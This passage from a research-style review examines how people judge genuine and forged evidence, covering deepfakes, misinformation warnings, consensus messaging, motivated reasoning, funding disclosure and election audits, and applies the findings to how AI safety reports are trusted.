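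Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe these videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. However, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fact-checks did reduce the harm in an experiment with 2,085 people. In that experiment, fake videos suggesting a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice damaged reputations, but fake stories in text alone did not. Other studies have found less difference between video and text. Barari and colleagues found deepfakes about as credible as false stories in text or audio, and PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment in which deepfakes may have done no better than plain text.

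A forged video of a scientist confessing to rigged safety tests might therefore damage an evaluator's reputation for several days among people who suspect it is fake. These experiments don't show whether a favourable fake that people doubt can improve a company's reputation in the same way.

### What exposure and warnings do to belief in genuine material

In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick suggested that deepfakes might do their main damage by creating uncertainty. A viewer may reject the false content but still become less sure what to believe, which may reduce their trust in news. Consistent with this, Grohmann and colleagues found that the more participants thought the genuine video had been manipulated, the less they trusted the media, although the correlation was weak (−0.20) and the distrust may have come first. Schiff and colleagues cite Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022)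 for a broader worry that people who feel they can no longer trust their eyes and ears will distrust everything, authentic or not.

*Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara et al., 2026) tested exposure more directly. Half of the 100 participants first watched videos clearly labelled as AI-generated, while a control group watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched a second set of videos, all made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos doubted the second set more and were less confident in their judgements. This extra doubt was misplaced, and clearly labelling the AI videos had not prevented it.

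The best evidence on warnings comes from online experiments with about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw a social media post containing a fact-check, advice on judging the news, or a report about misinformation, then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. Most of these posts reduced belief in false claims in the United States and Poland, but many also reduced belief in true claims. None had a clear effect in Hong Kong.

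In the American data, only the two kinds of fact-check made people better at telling true claims from false ones. A fact-check that named the politician responsible lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and of true claims by 0.11. A news report that warned about misinformation lowered ratings of false claims by 0.14 and of true ones by 0.13, so its effect was almost entirely to make people more sceptical in general. Advice on spotting biased news did even worse, lowering ratings of true claims by 0.10 without clearly reducing belief in false ones.

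All of these effects had disappeared when the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later. One warning is therefore unlikely to make a reader permanently cynical or careful. But people who follow AI news may read such a warning every week, and the effect of a single exposure is little evidence of how repeated warnings affect them.

Science posts resemble safety reports more closely than political scandals do. The Debrief describes an experiment in which more than 400 people judged social media posts about science. Telling them that AI had written a post could make false information seem more credible and correct information less so. If an evaluator disclosed that it had used AI to draft a sound report, readers might likewise trust the report less.

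### Training people to spot misinformation

Some psychologists think training can work better than warnings. Their approach, called inoculation, exposes people to a weak dose of manipulation so that they learn to resist it later. The best-known examples are online games such as *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Researchers typically asked people to rate true and fake news items before and after playing, and many reported that players became better at rejecting the fakes.

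*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed this research using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say "fake". In a simple version of the theory, every headline arouses some suspicion, and the reader calls it fake when that suspicion passes a threshold. Fake headlines tend to arouse more suspicion than true ones, but some true headlines arouse more than some fake ones. Training could increase the difference in suspicion between the two kinds of headline, or it could merely lower the threshold.

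Suppose someone rejects 69% of fake headlines and 31% of true ones before playing the game. If the game lowers their threshold for rejecting a headline by half a standard deviation and changes nothing else, they will reject 84% of the fakes and 50% of the true ones. An experimenter who counted only the fakes would report an improvement of 15 percentage points, even though the player was no better at telling true headlines from fake ones.

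Researchers can separate better discrimination from greater scepticism by using the whole rating scale. They treat each point on the scale in turn as the threshold for calling an item false, and plot the share of fake items that people would reject against the share of true items they would reject. Better discrimination raises the resulting curve, while greater scepticism only moves people along it. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that when the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination. Players called more of the news false, whether it was true or fake.

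Four research teams repeated a test of the game *Bad News* with more true tweets than the original had used. All four confirmed that the game reduced belief in false tweets, but it reduced belief in true tweets by the same amount or nearly so. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* explains that earlier studies had not accounted for the true stories that players rejected after the game.

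Defenders of the games have several replies. Scimex's *Could an online game help to discern fake news from real?* reports that 15 minutes of *Bad News* increased resistance to misinformation that had gone viral, a more realistic test than invented headlines. *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024) found that the training also works on false stories from people's own political side, where readers are usually less careful. But greater resistance to false stories does not by itself answer the criticism, because a player who rejected everything would also reject every false story.

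Evidence that players get better at telling true headlines from fake ones would counter the objection that the games only make people more suspicious. A study in India found such an improvement, but people judged one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the improvement could have come from the headlines unless the two sets were equally hard. The most useful evidence is in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, which found that discernment improves when feedback exercises accompany the games. This makes sense, because players who learn that a headline they rejected was true have a reason to be less quick to reject the next one.

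The dispute continues, and *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* lists papers on both sides as recent as 2026. But the two camps may disagree less than it seems, since one has shown that the basic games do little to improve discernment and the other that feedback can improve it. Regulators or insurers could therefore train staff on a mix of genuine and forged safety reports, telling them after each one whether they were right. Ordinary readers seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them which of the reports they dismissed were real.

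### How far politicians' scandals resemble safety reports

In the clearest estimate, a single false cry of forgery cut the share of people who believed a true story from 44% to about 36%, so nearly one in five of those who would have believed it no longer did. The Dutch pretest found a drop of about half a point on a seven-point scale. Both figures are averages for people who read the accusation straight after the evidence. In ordinary life, many people would see only the evidence or only the accusation, or would see a correction later.

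In one way, the comparison understates the danger to safety reports, because the false claims of forgery worked best against text and safety evidence is nearly all text. Most readers would not know what a genuine log or internal memo looks like. Few can judge whether a failure rate of 12% is plausible, which is harder than understanding an offensive remark.

In another way, it overstates the danger. Participants in the American experiments read a transcript with little sign of where it came from, so they could only weigh the politician's word against an anonymous story. A published evaluation has a named author who can confirm it the same day, so a company that called it a forgery would soon look foolish. The scandal experiments are a better guide to leaks. If an employee anonymously leaks an internal memo about a failed test, the public has nobody to ask except the company, which may say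 the memo is fake.

When a report has been published, a company is more likely to admit that the document is genuine and dispute the test. In that case, the mock-jury experiments are more relevant, as is the Dutch finding that an accusation of error does as much harm as an accusation of forgery.

The experiments also tested only one direction of denial. In each, the accused politician or an outside critic attacked genuine evidence, and the evidence about politicians was always damaging. Many verified safety claims are favourable to the company, so its critics and competitors have the motive to call them fake. Audiences may discount a denial from someone defending their own reputation, who has an obvious reason to lie, but they may be less suspicious of a critic who seems to have nothing to gain.

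How much the duration of the loss matters depends on how soon the audience must decide. Doubt about the Dutch speech lasted at least three days, while the effects of the American warnings had gone within a week. A regulator who spends six months on a decision has time to check one false accusation and recover from it, but a legislator who hears it the night before a vote doesn't.

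## Science-communication experiments on expert agreement and doubt

A reader who accepts that a report is genuine may still decide that its author is not an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman studied how people make that decision. They surveyed 1,500 American adults about their values, then described an invented scientist with a doctorate, a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. His credentials were the same for all participants, but some read a passage in which he called climate change an established risk, while others read one in which he called the evidence unsettled.

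When a scientist called climate change an established risk, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to consider him an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to consider him one. The same pattern appeared for nuclear waste and for laws on carrying concealed guns. Kahan calls this cultural cognition, the tendency of people to fit their view of the facts, including who counts as an expert, to the values of their own group. If it applies to AI, a safety report with distinguished signatories may persuade only people who already liked its conclusion.

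### Telling people that scientists agree

Other experiments have tested the effect of telling people how many scientists agree. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 adults online for the widest of these, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Participants first estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Their average estimate was about 12 points below the true figure of roughly 97%. One group then read a single sentence giving that figure, while a control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. After a short distraction about a science-fiction film, everyone answered again.

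The table gives each effect in standard deviations. The last column shows the percentage of the control group that the average reader of the message would score above, so 50% means no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of the message | Share of control group outranked |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
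| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People readily changed their estimates of what scientists think, changed their own beliefs a little, and hardly changed what they wanted done. Earlier meta-analyses found similar results, with effects of 0.56 on estimates of what scientists think and about 0.1 on beliefs and worry.

The message did not backfire among people likely to resist it. Right-leaning participants and those who distrusted climate scientists revised their estimates more than others did, mainly because their initial estimates were less accurate. Van der Linden (2017) had already argued in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* that Kahan's theory predicts more polarisation after such messages, and that this has mostly not happened.

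The two sets of results are compatible. Someone can accept that 97% of climate scientists agree while denying that a particular scientist is an expert. Kahan's experiment also measured a gap between groups, while the consensus experiments measured a message's average effect on people.

The largest effect may also partly reflect some participants repeating a number they had just read. The sample was unusual, since 68% had a university degree and most came through social media and mailing lists. Supporters of these messages reply that people's estimate of scientific agreement is a "gateway" to their other beliefs. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, found this pattern among 1,104 Americans, and Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, found it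 among psychology students for both climate change and genetically modified food. For vaccination, however, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that the messages raised estimates of scientific agreement by about 10 points but found no evidence that this increased support for vaccines.

The 27-country experiment's most important limit for AI safety is that no participant saw a false claim of consensus. Participants believed one sentence that supposedly came from a database of media statements, and they might have believed an invented percentage just as readily. The experiment therefore measured whether a consensus claim persuades people, but not whether they can tell a true claim from a false one.

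### Motivated reasoning or ordinary updating?

Kahan and his colleagues attributed their result to motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence to support the conclusion one wants to reach. But people without that motive could have produced the same result.

Suppose two people think there is an 80% chance that a scientist is competent, and that competent scientists are right 99% of the time and incompetent ones half the time. One person is 99% sure that climate change is dangerous and the other is 99% sure that it is not. If the scientist calls it dangerous, then by Bayes' rule the first person should become 89% confident that the scientist is competent, and the second only 14%. That gap of 75 points is as large as the one Kahan found, though neither person was trying to protect a belief. If every 99% in the example is changed to 90%, the gap is only 28 points. Researchers can therefore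 learn little from the size of the gap unless they also know how sure people were beforehand.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard designs change more than how welcome the information is. In one, researchers describe the same methods but switch the conclusion, much as Kahan did. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile political party. Both designs also change other things that affect reasoning, such as how plausible the information seems or how far people trust its source.

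In experiments that the political scientist Alexander Coppock describes in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), people with opposing views who received the same information usually changed their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. This counts against the idea that unwelcome evidence generally strengthens people's original views. It does not rule out bias, because people can move in the right direction but less than they should.

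To isolate the motive, Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, gave people messages that offered no evidence about whether their source was truthful. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, refugees and gun laws, each time giving a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying either that the true answer was higher or that it was lower, and had to judge whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied.

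Participants had just said that "higher" and "lower" were equally likely, so each message was as probable from the liar as from the truthful source and should not have affected their trust in the source. But they rated messages that suited their political party 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages that didn't. The bias was clear on eight of the nine political topics and appeared again in a new sample a year later. On these topics, people also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true messages that corrected them.

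Motivated reasoning is therefore real, but its effect in this test was much smaller than Kahan's 70-point gap. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the result suggests that much of Kahan's gap could have come from what people already believed.

Researchers can also separate the two explanations by studying people who want one outcome but expect another. Before the 2016 American presidential election, one team asked people which candidate they wanted to win and which they expected to win, then showed them new evidence about the likely result. Participants responded more to evidence that favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it matched what they had expected, which is hard to explain by prior beliefs alone.

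Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a clean test of motivated reasoning has to manipulate the motive itself. For AI safety claims, an experimenter could randomly give some participants a financial stake in an invented AI company and show everyone the same audit. If those with a stake found a favourable audit more convincing, the random assignment would rule out prior beliefs as the explanation.

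It is also unclear whether more careful thinkers are more biased. *Bayesian or biased?* reports that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up with political beliefs closer to what Bayes' rule required. It found little support for the theory that careful thinkers are better at finding reasons to reject unwelcome evidence.

Evidence that an evaluator is independent should help persuade readers who merely distrust the evaluator, but it may do little to persuade those who own shares in the company being evaluated or have campaigned against it.

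### Manufactured and minority dissent

A company that cannot refute a finding can still make it look disputed. The standard example is a petition in which more than 31,000 supposed scientists reject the evidence for climate change. Most of those listed have no background in climate science, and some names were fake.

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* tested this petition on about 2,000 Americans. The table shows how much each combination of messages changed people's estimates of scientific agreement.

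| What participants saw | Change in estimate |
|---|---|
| The 97% figure | +20 points |
| The petition | −9 points |
| The 97% figure, then the petition | about 0 |
| The figure, a general warning, then the petition | +6.5 points |
| The figure, a detailed rebuttal, then the petition | +13 points |

The petition cancelled the entire benefit of an accurate message, and petitions are among the easiest things to fake. Warning people that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the benefit, and explaining what was wrong with this petition preserved about two thirds. This matches the mock-jury finding that a specific explanation of a flaw works better than general opposition.

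Real disagreement can have a similar effect if the presentation exaggerates it. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people exactly how many economists on a panel took each side of various questions. Some participants also read one comment from each side. The comments made them worse at telling questions on which nearly all the economists agreed from questions that divided the panel. A news report that quotes one evaluator and one critic could therefore make readers worse at judging how much experts agree, even if it also gives accurate numbers.

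Većkalov and colleagues gave a third group the 97% figure and added that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. Adding the second figure did not increase worry, support for action or belief in a crisis. One possible reason is that participants had already estimated that figure almost correctly. Another is that 88% leaves a visible minority of dissenters, and earlier studies had found that even a little perceived dissent can weaken consensus messages.

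### Admitting uncertainty

Evaluators may worry that admitting uncertainty will give their critics grounds to attack them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the true figure could be higher or lower.

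People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. An evaluator who estimates that a safeguard fails 4% of the time should therefore lose little trust by adding that the true rate is probably between 2% and 7%. The evaluator should lose more by writing instead that the result is "subject to some uncertainty".

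In 2020, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on how audiences respond to scientific uncertainty. Reporting error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while reporting that scientists disagreed usually had negative effects. This is a problem for AI evaluators, who can give a range for a failure rate but often disagree about whether the test measures anything that matters.

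### How doctors weigh drug-company funding

Doctors are a useful comparison for regulators and insurers because they are professionally trained, must make decisions, and regularly read studies funded by companies with something to sell. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues independently varied a study's quality and its funding source. Science-Based Medicine quotes their methods and results at length.

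The researchers invented three drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and wrote nine clinical trial summaries for each. The summaries covered every combination of high, medium or low rigour with three versions of the funding information. One version did not mention funding. Another named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, as the funder. In the third, a large drug company had paid for the trial and the lead author had financial ties to it. Rigour depended on features such as randomisation, blinding, sample size and length of follow-up. Every trial reported a statistically significant benefit of about the same size, so doctors could not judge a trial's quality by its results.

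The team invited 503 internal medicine specialists, and 269 took part. Each read three summaries, one for each drug, and saw each level of rigour and each funding statement once. The table shows how each feature changed the odds that a doctor would be more willing to prescribe the drug.

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| High rigour against medium | 3.07 |
| Low rigour against medium | 0.64 |
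| Company funding against no mention of funding | 0.68 |
| Company funding against NIH funding | 0.52 |

If 60% of doctors were willing to prescribe the drug after an NIH trial, an odds ratio of 0.52 means that about 44% would be willing after a company trial, rather than half as many.

The doctors showed discernment about methods. Moving from low to high rigour multiplied the odds by about 4.8, a much larger effect than that of funding. They did better than most mock jurors, though the summaries stated the relevant features plainly. But they showed general scepticism about company funding, since the penalty for it was similar at every level of rigour. They even rated identical methods as less rigorous when a company had funded the trial.

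Kesselheim and his colleagues worried that this scepticism could keep doctors from acting on good research, because a well-designed trial leaves a sponsor less room to bias the result. David Gorski, the surgeon who wrote the Science-Based Medicine article, accepts part of this but points out that selective reporting can undermine even the best-designed trial. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* adds that readers cannot see withheld data, unpublished failures or ghostwriting. If these are more common in company research, trusting it less is rational, though nobody knows how much less.

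The penalty should be larger for weak trials if readers suspect that sponsors mainly exploit loose designs, and larger for strong trials if they suspect that sponsors sometimes buy the whole result. In the earlier worked example, a genuine audit's likelihood ratio of 9 falls by nearly half when one report in ten is fraudulent. At the same fraud rate, a weaker audit, which passes 70% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, starts with a ratio of 2.3 and loses only about 15%. The doctors' even penalty lies between these two patterns and may be reasonable when they don't know which suspicion is right.

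### Do readers notice funding when nobody points it out?

The doctors may have guessed what the researchers wanted to know. The invitation described a study of prescribing decisions, but NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) reports that the doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures. Each doctor also saw all three funding statements, which would have made the differences obvious.

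In two European experiments, researchers hid the purpose better and found no clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed each of 354 French general practitioners a summary adapted from one of 75 real company-funded trials. Disclosing the funding raised average confidence in the conclusions by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and disclosing both the funding and the researchers' financial ties lowered it by 0.4 points. Neither change was distinguishable from chance.

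Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to judge a single summary of an invented trial. The average credibility rating was 4.64 out of 10 with company funding and 4.76 without. Yet they strongly agreed (8.0 out of 10) that drug companies can influence results. They apparently did not apply this general knowledge to the trial they were reading.

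These results are more compatible with Kesselheim's than they seem. By a standard conversion, the fall in confidence he found was about 0.19 standard deviations. The French experiment was designed to detect a larger effect, of 0.5, and its results are compatible with a fall of more than one point out of ten. The Dutch results are also compatible with a modest fall. Together, the three experiments suggest that disclosing company money has a small effect on a professional who reads one report, and perhaps a larger one when the reader can compare several.

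The Dutch psychiatrists did react to the trial's result. They rated its credibility 5.10 when the new drug was no better than an existing one and 4.29 when it was better. This resembles the theoretical conclusion that bad news remains convincing when some good news is bought. But a reader reasoning this way would have been especially suspicious of good news from a company-funded trial, and the psychiatrists marked down good news equally whoever funded the trial.

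An AI evaluator who discloses a developer's funding can therefore expect some loss of trust, mainly from readers who compare reports or hear a critic mention the money. Hiding the funding would keep relevant information from readers. Kesselheim's team proposed going beyond disclosure by making trial plans and data available, preventing selective reporting and having independent reviewers check the outcomes. AI evaluators could do the same, which would give readers reason to trust good reports more than bad ones.

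### When experts disagree about AI

Climate scientists agree about the main facts, so a message about their agreement can be simple and true. AI experts are more divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, academics and engineers, who fell into two broad camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they may be unable to control. A message claiming near-unanimity for either view would therefore be false.

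The experts agreed more on a narrower point, with 78% of those surveyed thinking that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But this is a smaller majority than the 88% that added nothing to the climate message, and someone who is concerned about a risk could hold almost any opinion about whether a particular model is safe.

Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to learn them.

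*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives some evidence of how hearing the arguments affects people's estimates of the risk. Researchers surveyed the audience at a Harvard event before and after it. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Self-described experts were the only group in which every change was downward, though there were very few of them.

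The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the shift among newcomers. This is 2⁹, which nine upward moves and no downward ones would produce, so the group may have contained only about 15 people. There was no control group, and the audience was far from typical. After the event, 96% of the respondents whose answers could be matched agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll and about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. The event also exposed people to arguments, which is different from telling them how many experts agree.

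Neither of these studies randomly assigned people to hear that AI experts agree or disagree, so the climate and drug-trial experiments remain the closest guide. They suggest that evaluators should report agreement only on specific findings. Experts who disagree about whether AI could escape human control may still agree that a safeguard failed in a particular test. If five laboratories repeated that test and all saw the failure, a report could truthfully say so. Readers would probably accept that count more easily than they would change their minds about regulation. The report should also name the laboratories so that readers can confirm the count with them.

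## Audits in elections, finance and pollution control

Auditors have checked election results, company accounts and factory emissions for decades, often for people who doubted the outcome in advance. Their record bears on whether a way of organising audits makes them more accurate, and on the separate question of whether it makes people believe them more. Researchers have studied belief most closely in American elections, while the best evidence on accuracy comes from factories in western India.

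### How officials recount a sample of ballots

Most American voters mark a paper ballot, which a scanner then counts. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Post Election Tabulation Audit Overview* (2024) describes how auditors check the scanner's count against a sample of the ballots. Many states fix the sample size in advance, usually at 1% to 5% of ballots or precincts.

Auditing a fixed share of ballots can be far too little for a close local race. Suppose 2,000 people vote for a town council seat and the scanner reports a win by 18 votes. If that result is wrong, the scanner must have given at least ten ballots to the wrong candidate. A 1% audit, which examines 20 ballots, would miss all ten about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Even a 10% audit would miss them about 35% of the time.

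A risk-limiting audit avoids this problem. Officials first choose a risk limit, the largest chance they will accept of letting a wrong result stand. They calculate the sample size from the risk limit and the winning margin. To start the random selection, they often roll ten-sided dice in public. Staff then find each selected paper ballot and compare it with the machine's record. If the sample does not support the result strongly enough, they recount every ballot.

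When the margin is wide, the sample can be tiny. In Kenya's 2017 presidential election, the reported winner led by about 9% of the 15.6 million votes. That result could be wrong only if at least 4.5% of the ballots had gone to the wrong candidate. The chance that n ballots picked at random include none of these is:

(1 − 0.045)ⁿ

With 100 ballots the chance is 1%. The formula doesn't include the number of voters, so 100 ballots would be enough for a city or a continent. Real audits use more cautious formulas that allow for a few stray errors. *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann, 2021) gives a best-case sample of 166 ballots for Kenya. In Denver in 2020, officials needed 523 ballots out of about 394,000 to meet a risk limit of 4%.

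This guarantee covers only the counting of the paper. If someone has lost, added or replaced ballots, a perfect recount will confirm the wrong result. Georgia's secretary of state said that a full hand count and a machine recount had proved the state's 2020 presidential result accurate. Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, argues that they provided no evidence that the result was right, though he sees no evidence that it was wrong. Forty-five states claim to audit at least some contests, but Free Speech For People (2025), an advocacy group, argues that most swing-state audits of the 2024 election provided no strong independent evidence of who had won.

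An AI evaluation is also a sample, drawn from all the ways people might use a system. Evaluators have no complete list of those uses to draw from at random, as election officials do with ballots, so they can't calculate a risk limit. This makes it even more important for them to describe how they chose their tests.

### A sound sample that looks too small

Dalela and her colleagues suspected that voters would find such small samples unconvincing. In March 2021 they asked 105 Americans to imagine that officials planned a risk-limiting audit of an election with about three million voters. Most participants liked the idea, and 70% thought the audit would probably or definitely increase their confidence in the result.

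Participants then said how many ballots the auditors should examine. The median answer was 6.9%, or roughly 200,000 ballots, and 12 of the 83 people who gave a usable answer wanted a full recount. The researchers next told participants how many ballots the method required, which ranged from 51 to 2,372 depending on the margin, and that the auditors would be 99% certain of the outcome. The share of participants who expected the audit to increase their confidence fell to 44%, and the share who expected no increase rose from 17% to 45%.

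The method that controls the risk of a wrong result checks so few ballots that people find it absurd, while a flat 5% sample sounds thorough but may miss an error in a close race. The drop may be larger than in real life, because participants had just committed themselves to a much higher number. Nobody had explained to them why so few ballots are enough, and the study did not test whether an explanation would help.

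Evaluators of AI systems could face the same reaction. A report based on 200 well-chosen tests may persuade fewer people than one based on 50,000 near-identical questions, even if the 200 tests are better evidence.

### What gives voters confidence in an audit

*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of belief in audits. It reports several experiments on a sample of 2,000 Americans. In the first, everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. A control group read nothing more. The other three groups also read that audits had not changed the outcome, and two of these read that one state had found a difference of either 0.02% or 1% in its vote count.

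Telling participants only that audits had confirmed the result did not change their confidence, although an experiment published in 2012 had found that news of an audit increased trust. Participants who also read about a discrepancy became slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the effect was almost the same whether the discrepancy was 0.02% or 1%. None of the messages clearly changed participants' belief that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as intended.

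Only two of the nine comparisons reached statistical significance, and the one for the 1% discrepancy was no longer significant when the researchers included inattentive participants. The results are therefore only weak evidence that a specific figure makes an audit sound real. Party loyalty mattered far more. In the control group, Democrats were about 0.45 more confident than Republicans that the right candidate had won, a gap more than seven times as large as the effect of either figure.

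The researchers consider it rational for voters to overlook a few miscounted votes when the winner is correct. But participants may simply not have known what a normal discrepancy looks like. An error of 1% is more than four times the margin by which Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020, yet people found it about as reassuring as an error one-fiftieth the size. When the researchers supplied a standard of comparison, people used it. In a separate question, a candidate had won by 1,000 votes and the audit's count differed from the original by 10, 100 or 500. Compared with a difference of 10 votes, confidence was 0.05 lower for 100 and 0.15 lower for 500. Readers of an AI safety report would likewise need to know what failure rate is tolerable before they could interpret the reported rate.

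The second experiment was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an option to measure the effect of each. Participants read descriptions of audits in two counties and chose the county whose results they trusted more, and they did this three times. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a county's chance of being chosen.

| Feature | Compared with | All | Republicans | Democrats |
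|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results posted publicly | Results not shared | +22 | +23 | +24 |
| Results given to the media | Results not shared | +18 | +17 | +19 |
| 10% of ballots audited | 1% audited | +15 | +18 | +12 |
| Outside contractor ran the audit | Local officials ran it | +3 | +12 | −5 |
| Audit differed by 100 ballots | No difference | +1 | +7 | −4 |
| Republican won | Democrat won | −2 | +15 | −14 |

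Publication had the largest effect, and Republicans and Democrats agreed about it. They also agreed that auditing more ballots was better, which fits the reaction to small samples in the risk-limiting study. The number of errors had almost no effect on average.

Jaffe and his colleagues conclude that who runs an audit also matters more than the number of errors. The choice of auditor made little difference on average, but only because Republicans and Democrats responded in opposite ways. The researchers attribute this split to two disputed reviews of the 2020 election. In Arizona, Republican legislators hired the company Cyber Ninjas to re-examine the vote, and in Wisconsin the Republican speaker of the state assembly hired a former judge. Democrats attacked the Arizona review as partisan, and the Wisconsin review also became a partisan fight. Many Republicans may therefore see an outside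 contractor as independent, while many Democrats may see one as partisan.

Republicans were also more confident when an audit found 100 discrepancies than when it found none. If this result is not due to chance, it is consistent with the earlier theoretical point that a critical finding is evidence that the auditor has not been bribed.

*Trust in the Count*, the version of the study that Loffredo lists as forthcoming in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, keeps the conclusion that how officials conduct an audit matters more than what they find. Its abstract adds that the findings reinforce the expectation that audits increase trust. The conjoint results support this for some features of audits, but the first experiment provides only weak evidence that audits themselves increase trust.

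Neither experiment tested whether participants could tell a good audit from a bad one. Participants never saw the two side by side, and nothing in the results suggests that they would have given a careless auditor less credit for posting results online. Careless auditors can also publish their findings, as Cyber Ninjas did.

### Showing people the process and the ballots

A larger experiment confirms that people respond to an audit's procedure. Just before the 2024 election, more than 6,000 Americans saw either a graphic about an audit in an example jurisdiction or one about recycling. According to The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, all the audit graphics increased confidence in that jurisdiction's elections. The graphic that explained the process step by step had the largest effect, and the one about the results had the smallest.

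The extra confidence did not extend to participants' own localities, their states or the nation. This is reasonable, since an audit in one place is little evidence about another, so one good audit cannot settle a national dispute. Similarly, readers who believe an audit of one AI model need not think better of the developer's next model.

Some officials in Florida have gone further and published images of the ballots. In 2022, researchers at Florida State University worked with Leon County to put its ballot images online, after processing them to protect voters' privacy. Visitors to the website can see individual ballots, including ones with mistakes, and the audit's results. The project added Osceola County in 2024 and Palm Beach County in 2026.

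Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, surveyed 2,439 Florida voters in two samples to test whether viewing an election audit increases voters' confidence. One group looked for their own county's audit report, another explored the Leon County website, and a control group saw neither. The researchers also examined people who looked for a report and found none, because they expected its absence to reduce confidence. They conclude that viewing an audit can increase confidence, that the format matters, and that interactive websites are promising. They have not yet compared good audit reports with poor ones, which would come closer to measuring discernment.

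Publishing ballot images lets outsiders look for errors, though it does not make the original count more accurate. A forger could still circulate a convincing fake image of a miscounted ballot, and officials would have to refute it by comparing it with the official image and the paper ballot. This would not convince voters who distrust both the website and the people guarding the paper ballots.

Other ways of showing people the process have similar limits. The Center for Transparent and Trusted Elections' *How to Build Trust in Elections* reports that tours of election facilities in Maricopa County, Arizona, can increase trust, especially among visitors who arrive sceptical. However, few of the most sceptical people are likely to book a two-hour tour. The centre also found that videos about election security increased trust even when claims of fraud followed, but this effect was gone a week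 later, as were the effects of the misinformation warnings described earlier.

### An accurate count that many people disbelieved

The 2020 presidential election shows that a vote count can be accurate and still be widely disbelieved. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) compiles every available tabulation audit, from 856 local jurisdictions in 27 states. The audits covered 6.2% of Donald Trump's votes and 6.9% of Joe Biden's, and shifted the net presidential count by about 0.007%. PsyPost's *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* notes that this is less than a thirtieth of the margin in Georgia, the closest state.

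The audited places were not a random sample of the country, since some states published no usable data. Counting ballots again also cannot show whether an ineligible person cast one. But if machines had switched enough votes to change the national result, audits on this scale would very probably have found more error.

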